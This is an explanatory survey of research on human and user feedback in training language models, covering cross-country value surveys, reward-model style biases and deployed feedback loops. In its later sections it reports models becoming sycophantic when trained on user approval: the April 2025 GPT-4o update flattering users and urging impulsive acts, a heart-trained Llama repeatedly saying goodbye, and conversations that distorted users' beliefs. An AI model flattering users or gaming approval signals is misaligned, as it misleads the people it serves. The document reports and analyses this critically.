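The Meta survey used the same prompts in every country, except for a few that did not translate well. Its main measures come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found two dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

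For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues prepared one reply for each end of a dimension and a balanced reply. The fourth option was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. Choosing the traditional or survival reply scored 0, the balanced reply 0.5 and the opposite reply 1. A person's average score showed which end of the dimension they preferred.

People varied widely within each country, but the five national distributions looked much alike. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, such as stage fright or a present for a five-year-old niece. Inglehart and Welzel used questions about God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ much more.

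Some of the variation between individuals must be noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. The main analysis left out every choice of the default reply, which made up 35% to 61% of choices depending on the country, so roughly three to five choices per dimension remained. Someone with no leaning, who picked among the three remaining replies at random, would typically score about 0.2 above or below the middle of the scale. The survey is therefore better evidence that the countries resemble one another on such prompts than of any one person's values.

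To cover more countries without recruiting raters in all of them, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built about 500,000 preference examples for 20 countries from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed representative samples in 92 countries. The survey includes people who would never join a website for paid studies. But they answered questions about their values, and the Meta survey suggests that national differences on such questions may not carry over to everyday chatbot requests.

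Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that their PLURAL data are useful. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged replies from models trained on the data to be more representative of their national values. However, a person could think a reply represents their country's values better and still prefer a different one for themselves.

### The replies that raters never see

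A representative group of raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues gave their survey prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the replies. GPT-4o's classifications matched existing human labels 80–91% of the time. In English, almost all the models' replies leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' replies shifted towards traditional and survival values.

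The models' English replies matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The researchers counted people as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models.

The 41% figure leaves out cases where people chose the default Llama reply, so it does not show that 59% of people dislike what the models write. When the default was one of the four options, Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, both above the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the prepared replies, which gave that side two options out of four. This is a fair reason, but people may also have chosen the default because it was a good answer. With the default included, preferences shifted towards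 self-expression, although a substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

The lack of variety is a problem for training even if most people are content with the default. Suppose somebody tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Let *q* stand for the general quality of a reply, *s* for how spiritual it is, and *w* for how much a user values that. The difference between the scores of two replies is then

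$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B) + w\,(s_A - s_B)$$

If both replies are secular, the last term is zero for any value of *w*. The user's choice then gives no information about whether they would have liked a spiritual reply, and collecting more choices between secular replies would not help.

Developers usually generate the candidate replies independently of one another, and rely on the randomness in the model's choice of words to make them differ. For the survey prompts, only 15% of sets of four replies made this way included even one traditional reply, and 30% included one with survival values. If all prompts were alike, 15% would mean that each reply had about a 4% chance of being traditional:

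$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^4 \approx 0.15$$

At that rate, a developer would have to show people about 23 replies to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably help, because the model can express the same values in many ways.

### Negatively correlated sampling

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They instruct the model to write four replies together, rather than separately, and to make them "represent diverse values", without naming any particular values. Averaged over the models, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply rose from 30% to 53%.

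To test whether this helps a model learn, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always chose the reply closest to one value. They trained a small Llama model on these choices and measured how often its new replies expressed that value more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50% means training changed nothing. The table shows the results for direct preference optimisation after a first round of training on the chosen replies.

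| Value to learn | Independent replies from one model | PRISM's original replies from 21 models | Negatively correlated replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, because most of them tended to favour the same values. Negatively correlated replies helped with all four values, including the two that the models already favoured. For example, a rater can show a preference for secular replies only if some of the other replies are not secular.

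GPT-4o acted as both rater and examiner, so the experiment shows that the model could learn each value as GPT-4o rated it. This is enough to compare the three sources of replies, because the same rater scored them all. The experiment is weaker evidence that the method would capture what people want or work for values outside these two dimensions.

The method is also limited to the values the model includes when it varies its replies. Four in ten sets still had no traditional reply, and generating more replies will not add a value the model always leaves out. Participants can fill such gaps if researchers let them describe a better reply when none of the options suits them. Zhang and colleagues did this in an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country, and the answers helped them decide which dimensions to test in the main survey of 15,000 people.

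### What a study of 57 people can detect

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, seems at first to contradict the finding that background matters. It tested a small model that rewrites harmful replies. In one example, a writer asks whether clothes affect how readers will accept them. The original reply says that readers will certainly judge badly dressed authors, and the rewrite is more measured. Fifty-seven people each compared 12 pairs of original and rewritten replies and gave reasons, and 17 of them also gave interviews.

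Participants preferred the rewritten reply in 66.8% of the 684 choices. Location, first language, and experience with AI or annotation had no statistically significant effect on this preference. Native English speakers chose the rewritten reply 272 times out of 396 (69%), and non-native speakers chose it 185 times out of 288 (64%).

The difference is 4.5 percentage points. If all the choices were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +12 points. But each person made 12 choices, which probably resemble one another. If the correlation between two choices by the same person were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.1 and the interval would widen to between −6 and +15 points. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference and a large one.

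A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 15 points, and would usually miss smaller ones. The researchers would need about 600 people to detect a 4.5-point difference as reliably. Comparisons involving the smallest groups are even less likely to detect a difference, since only six participants had annotation experience and only eight had no experience with AI.

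Background appeared to matter on two of the four criteria. For pairs about fairness, Candello and colleagues found that people whose first language was not English were much less likely to choose the rewritten reply (p = 0.0002), and location also had a significant effect. For pairs about relevance, people without annotation experience were less likely to choose it (p = 0.04). The researchers write in their abstract that background influenced people's evaluations, even though it had no significant effect on the overall preference. The language result would survive a correction for testing four characteristics on four criteria, but the relevance result would not, and it depends on the six participants who had annotated before. Even for language, participants chose the original reply in only about 20 of the 171 fairness comparisons, and the p-value is too small if the test ignored that each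 person made three of them. The language result justifies a larger study, but it is a poor estimate of how much language matters.

The participants came from several continents, but all worked for the same multinational company. Software engineers and managers in Brazil, India and the US who share an employer may agree more than the populations of those countries do. The task probably encouraged agreement too, because one of the two replies was often plainly harmful. HUMAINE, by contrast, compared capable models on ordinary requests, where people's tastes can differ more.

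A sample of 57 can still reveal large effects. On a question about moral values, 98% of participants preferred the rewritten reply, compared with 9% on a question about patriotism. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, but with only one question on each subject, it is unclear whether the subject or the particular wording was responsible.

The explanations and interviews showed why people sometimes preferred the original. Several participants complained that a rewritten reply had avoided the question, for instance when the user asked whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious. Others lost trust in a reply because of small grammatical mistakes. A few interviews can uncover such reasons even if most people do not share them. If one employee in ten held a particular view, 17 randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one such person 83% of the time. But the interviews could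 not show whether the true share was one in ten or one in four, and they would miss any view that nobody at the company held.

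## Training experiments: how the source of feedback changes the model

Surveys can show that people want different things from an AI system, but not whether models trained on their judgements will behave differently. To test that, researchers train copies of one model on different feedback and compare how the copies behave.

### The PRISM participants two years on

In September 2025, *PRISM-X* went back to people who had rated replies for PRISM in 2023 and had them try models trained on those ratings. The 530 people who took part came from 52 countries. Each talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which:

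- the base model, with only Meta's own preference training
- a pooled model, which the researchers trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings, using direct preference optimisation
- a personalised model, which they trained on the same ratings but with a short code for each rater
- a prompted model, which had no PRISM training but received a written description of the participant

The code consists of ten "soft tokens", strings of numbers that the model processes before the user's message as if they were words. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the model. Every comparison counts twice, once with the rater's own code and once with a general code for unknown users:

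$$\text{loss} = \alpha\,L_{\text{own code}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{general code}}$$

Each *L* is the standard direct preference optimisation loss, and α sets the balance. Each person's code is a weighted mix of shared components, so one person's ratings can also improve the codes of people with similar tastes.

Participants wrote an opening message, chose the best of the four replies, then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though no money changed hands. They did this for four topics, including emotional wellbeing, which PRISM did not include.

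| Model | Chosen on first reply | Odds of being chosen, relative to base | Odds of being ranked best after the conversation | Rating, relative to base | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.7 | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.6 | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.8 | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

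An odds ratio of 1.46 means participants picked the personalised model about 1.46 times for every time they picked the base model. The 95% confidence intervals were 1.30 to 1.65 for the personalised model and 1.16 to 1.48 for the pooled one. Pooled training produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings, and personal codes added only 1.5 points out of 100. That addition was statistically significant, but the final rankings showed no clear difference between the personalised and pooled models. Both models' advantage over the base model was about as large for emotional wellbeing as for the subjects in the training data.

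The experiment can't show whether the diversity of PRISM's raters explains the pooled model's success, because none of the four models was trained on ratings from a narrow group, such as 1,500 Americans. A less diverse pool might have done just as well. The evaluators had also supplied about a third of the pooled ratings, if they rated as much as other participants, so people who had never taken part might have liked the pooled model less.

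There was little data for the personal codes, since PRISM collected only about 46 ratings per person. The pooled model can also adapt to people indirectly, because what they ask about partly reveals their preferences. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants who reread their own 2023 description of how an AI should behave agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

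### Longer, more flattering and more specific

Part of the fine-tuned models' success came from length. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. If length had the same effect for every model, it alone would give the fine-tuned models odds of

$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$$

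relative to the base model, and the prompted model odds of 0.82. These figures are close to the actual odds for the pooled and prompted models, 1.31 and 0.80, but well short of the personalised model's 1.46. *PRISM-X* reports a similar pattern after a statistical adjustment for length. The personalised model kept a significant advantage on all three measures, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. Pooling looks so effective partly because it taught the model to write more. Longer replies may of course be better ones, if the extra text is useful.

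The researchers also had an AI model, GPT-5.4, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits, including sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences). The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it, and it estimates how much each trait contributed to the ratings.

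| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait, at equal length | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 points |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 points |
| Willingness to take a position | −0.11 | No clear effect | None |

On average, people rated the two fine-tuned models 6.9 points higher than the other two. Specific, concrete replies account for about a third of that difference, and flattery and friendliness together account for about a quarter. These estimates assume that the traits caused the higher ratings, which the experiment did not test directly. GPT-5.4 gave consistent scores when it repeated the task, but this does not show that people would recognise the same replies as flattering.

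A preference for flattery is an error in the feedback if people would reject it after careful consideration. Someone may enjoy a compliment on their business plan today and wish next month that the model had pointed out a flaw. The sessions lasted 52 minutes on average, which is too short to detect such regrets. Training on ratings like these still rewards flattery, and users complained about excessive flattery after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025.

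### Stated preferences, behaviour and simulated users

The interface also recorded which model people wrote to first, how many messages they sent to each and how much they typed. The favourite suggested by these behaviours matched people's explicit judgements only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for two random picks among four models. Ratings and willingness to pay agreed in 72% of cases.

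Even explicit judgements were not fully consistent. When the researchers converted a participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same session, the favourite matched only 69% of the time. But the low agreement with behaviour probably also has another cause. People may write more to a model for reasons other than liking it, such as to clarify a question it misunderstood.

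A developer who relied on behaviour alone would have drawn the wrong conclusions from this experiment. The personalised model attracted slightly more attention than the base model, but the pooled and prompted models did not differ from the base model. The developer would have concluded that pooled training was useless and prompting harmless, although people clearly preferred the pooled model and disliked the prompted one.

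*PRISM-X* tested an even cheaper source of judgements by having GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's profile. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, its average ranking of the models was nearly the same as people's, with only the top two reversed. But it identified the individual's favourite only 40% of the time. It also chose the model listed first in 34% of trials and the one listed last in 15%, although the order was random. When it held its own conversations, it chose the first in 45% of trials and the last in 7%. More sophisticated simulations might do better, but this one was a fair guide to average preferences and of little use for telling individuals' preferences apart.

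### Who rates, and what researchers do with the ratings

All the human feedback in that experiment came from one pool. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on the judgements of different groups and also varied how they processed those judgements.

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person judged five replies to prompts about gender, such as one asking why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid". The replies came from a model without safety training, so some were offensive. Participants rated each reply on five 5-point scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies.

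Women and men saw the same kind of material, but the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher emotional awareness rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini scored the new replies for toxicity and emotional awareness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

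| What varied | Comparison | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women rather than men | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Raters | Liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| Raters | White rather than Black participants | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Rating scale | Five points rather than two | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| Disagreement | All ratings rather than a majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
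| Disagreement | All ratings rather than unanimous ones only | Toxicity 0.203 lower |
| Training method | Direct preference optimisation rather than GRPO | Toxicity 0.139 lower, emotional awareness 0.055 higher |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

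By these figures, the handling of disagreement and the training method mattered more than the raters' background and the rating scale. Ali and colleagues stress that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries information about safety. Their data support a more modest conclusion, because the methods also leave different amounts of data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting leaves 1,761 labels, one for each reply. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so requiring unanimity leaves only about 260. A model trained on so little data would probably change less, whatever the labels were.

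Averaging allows a fairer comparison with the majority vote, since both leave one label per reply. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.229 compared with the untrained models, nearly as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and much more than the majority vote (0.158). The likely reason is that three people choosing among five options often have no majority. If they rate a reply 1, 2 and 4, the rounded average is 2, but a vote has no winner. The researchers broke such ties at random, according to the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which would explain why voting did little better than taking a single rater's answer (0.146). With so few raters per item, developers should keep or average the ratings, but the experiment doesn't show that minority views in particular made the models safer.

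The comparison of rating scales has a similar limitation. Every participant used a five-point scale, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral answers for the two-point version. This shows what is lost when a developer discards detail, but people given only two options might have answered differently.

In all three comparisons of raters by background, the group that judged the original replies more harshly produced the model that scored better. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and it agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies. If GPT-4o-mini and the experts share the harsher standard, a model trained by more lenient raters would score worse even if it suited those raters perfectly. The researchers did not ask conservatives which of the two models they found more emotionally aware. The comparison by ethnicity also used small samples, because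 the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings per scale and the researchers used equal numbers of ratings from both groups.

### How a slight taste for style becomes a strong one

Some biases appear in feedback from every group, because hurried raters judge what they can see quickly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They told language models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the crowd workers who checked the results. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

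Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlooked more factual errors when the text sounded confident. When it sounded hesitant, the workers reported more factual errors than in normal text, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality score (0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more confident. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, was more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

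In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they could isolate one feature at a time. To test vagueness, one version might say that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat, and the other that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". They did the same for length, lists, jargon and flattery. Because rewriting can accidentally change other things, they rewrote the altered answer again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference data.

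On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed in more than half, usually because the reward model scored the vague or technical answer higher and people did not prefer it. Lists caused little disagreement, since people favored them about as much as the reward models did. The reward models favored flattery slightly less than people did, but three commercial AI models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

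A small imbalance in the training data can produce a strong preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork and found that when only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if nothing else differed, these shares would correspond to a bonus of 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon. A difference in content can easily outweigh such a bonus. But if two answers differ only in style, even 0.18 points decides the comparison every time, because a reward model always gives the same answer the same score. Preference fine-tuning can therefore raise scores by adding jargon without changing the content.

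This explains how a weak tendency among raters could become a strong one in the model, but the origin of the reward models' preference for vagueness is less certain, because the clearest imbalances the study reports in the training data concern lists and jargon. Skywork also combines several older datasets, and the analysis does not separate them by how people gave their judgements.

Researchers can sometimes trace a bias to individual labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that estimates how a reward model's errors on a test set would change if one training example counted slightly more. To detect length bias, the researchers used a test set in which the better answer was always the shorter one. Labels that made the model worse on this set were therefore likely to favour length for its own sake. When the researchers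 planted such labels in Anthropic's data, the method found them more reliably than GPT-4o did. They also applied it to the original data, and human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. These were the most suspicious cases, so the share of mislabelled comparisons in the whole dataset could be far lower.

Adding training examples can reduce a reward model's bias without new human judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. It rose from 13% to 17% for lists and from 41% to 44% for flattery, because the models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Developers therefore need some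 careful human judgements to find out which features a reward model favours too much before they correct it.

### Values that come from pretraining

A reward model may get some of its values from the language model it is built from rather than from raters, because that language model has already absorbed patterns from text during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this influence remains in the reward model.

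Researchers put questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten leading reward models and had them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer. Reward models based on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those based on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement for Llama-based models.

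The same difference was already present in the language models, before any reward training. To show this, Christian and colleagues treated Llama as if it were a fine-tuned version of Gemma and asked what reward would have produced it. This uses the same ratio of probabilities as direct preference optimisation. Rare words can have extreme ratios even though neither model would ever use them, so the researchers weighted each word by its average probability:

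$$\text{score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here *p* is the probability of the word in Gemma and *q* its probability in Llama. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, the score is 0.48. A word with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a much larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000003. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. The gap between the two words appeared in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers compared, and it generally grew with model size.

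To separate the influence of pretraining from that of the raters, researchers can train at least two base models on at least two sources of feedback:

| | Feedback source 1 | Feedback source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Base model 2 | *c* | *d* |

Each letter stands for how strongly the finished reward model favours some value. The differences *a* − *c* and *b* − *d* show the influence of the base model, because the feedback is the same within each pair. The differences *a* − *b* and *c* − *d* show the influence of the feedback. If *a* − *b* and *c* − *d* are unequal, the effect of the feedback depends on the base model.

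Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma models in this way, with identical settings, on two datasets that did not overlap. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the base model mattered a great deal. In one dataset, with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In the other, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons and found that removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text.

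The small effect of the dataset does not mean that raters hardly matter, because the researchers had not chosen the two datasets for differences in the raters' values. Ali and colleagues chose groups that judged differently, and found differences between the resulting models. Those models had started from the same base, so pretraining cannot explain the differences. It also cannot explain the gap between the base and pooled models in *PRISM-X*. The evidence from single-word answers is limited, since a preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on a long reply about a tax return.

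Even so, this is a problem for in-depth feedback, because careful judgements are slow to collect. At six minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take 10,000 hours. A reward model trained on only a few thousand careful judgements could keep much of what it learned in pretraining, and a developer might mistake the model's values for those of the people in the laboratory. Richer judgements may shift a model further than simple choices do, but Christian and colleagues tested only simple choices.

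### The missing comparison

Apparently nobody has published an experiment that trains one model on in-depth feedback and another on at-scale feedback about the same items. Existing studies vary who rates, how much feedback there is or how researchers process it, but the judgements remain fairly quick.

Two datasets come close. In MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used to compare signals of preference strength, two crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. A researcher could train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the crowd workers'. This would test the effect of expertise rather than of how feedback is collected, since both groups filled in the same form. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares reward models that learn from ratings, from preferences and from written justifications. The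 best one combined ratings with preferences and had the highest score at the time on the original RewardBench. The paper compares feedback formats, so it doesn't show whether a longer, more closely observed session would have changed what people preferred.

A direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs twice, once quickly and once in a session where they give reasons and repeat their choices. Half of them would start with the session. Since the people and the base model would be the same, selection error could not explain a difference between the two trained models. The researchers would also have to decide whether to equalize the number of judgements or the time spent. With equal numbers, they would learn whether the sessions improve a model at all. If they equalized time instead, the sessions would produce only about a sixth as many judgements, and the model trained on them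 might do worse simply because it kept more of the base model's values.

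## Evidence from deployed systems: learning from users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI's in-depth and large-scale feedback conflicted on an update to GPT-4o for ChatGPT. A few expert testers had doubts, but the large-scale results looked good, so the company released the update. Four days after the release began, it started to withdraw the update.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

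A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody touches the old one. OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the thumbs signal has a share *w* of the total weight, the flattering reply leads by

$$2w - (1 - w) = 3w - 1$$

The frank reply scores higher until *w* exceeds one third. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

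Before the launch, the company ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it.

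The doubts came from what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to a new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had passed every other check, and it chose to launch the update.

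The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers gave fewer judgements than the users, but each one was more informative. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but not why, or what they think of it a month later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The PRISM-X participants also rated more flattering models higher.

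### What the case cannot prove

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a different use of ChatGPT's memory of the user. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of any single change and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but all of them could still have contributed. For example, if a flattering reply scores one point below another reply and three changes each add 0.4 points to its score, only the three together put it ahead.

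The case also provides little evidence about how far to trust expert testers in general. Outsiders know about these doubts because the launch went wrong. To judge how reliable such doubts are, they would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. The testers do not represent users either, since they had absorbed OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and judged the update partly by that standard.

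Feedback from many users also helped expose the problem. After the release, OpenAI monitored this feedback and other signals, and by Sunday it was sure that something was wrong.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them. In the shorter account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to explore democratic input on the default personality. Neither account includes results. An early trial would produce richer comments, but selection error would remain because the commenters would be volunteers.

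### A live test with one weight changed

Meta has published the kind of test that OpenAI's accounts lack. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to replies, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of Llama, varying the weight on predicted hearts but not the weights on helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

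| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model that Meta trained on the choices of paid annotators. The "bye" column shows an unwanted effect of training on hearts. Users often add a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still writing. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

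The replies also became more cheerful. Their length hardly changed, so it cannot explain the increase in heart reactions. The reward model was poor at distinguishing between true and false answers, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, but this shows only that the reward model predicts hearts well. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, though people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return. Han and colleagues' test makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but does not confirm it, because they did not measure flattery.

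Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier picked out those that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a story of persecution or scripting messages to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and did the same when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users can only mark down harm they have noticed. Approval was well below average when they had acted on the AI's words in a way that did not reflect their values, probably because many already regretted it.

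The study cannot show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, Anthropic's reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such behaviour. A preference in raw clicks may therefore be weaker in the finished model.

### Who clicks and who votes

Little is public about the users who press these buttons. Apparently no major AI developer has published their age, education or country, or compared these users with those who never rate anything. Published figures mostly show how rarely users give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations.

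With so few responses, the result depends heavily on which users respond. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who are up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. If every user were ten times as likely to do so, and 62.5% of the model's replies satisfied people, only about 14% of the feedback would be positive. Meta's heart reactions may skew the result in the other direction, because people can use them only to show approval and tend to give them in emotional conversations.

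Researchers know somewhat more about voters on public comparison sites, where visitors write a prompt and choose between replies from two unnamed models. The most prominent site is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which tells visitors that more votes make its ranking more "reliable and representative". Extra votes make the ranking more representative only if they come from people who were missing before.

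*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of the site's votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, or about 70 each. Voting was far less concentrated than in Anthropic's early dataset. However, voters are logged by network address, so one person can be counted as several voters, and several people in the same office can be counted as one.

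Over time, these voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.9 points when the researchers compared each voter's votes only with that voter's own votes at other times, and controls for the language, content and difficulty of prompts barely changed the trend. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. A steady pool of raters is therefore not enough to make ratings comparable over time, because their standards can change. A thumbs-down also rates a single reply on its own, so its meaning may drift in the same way, whereas choices between two replies seem more stable.

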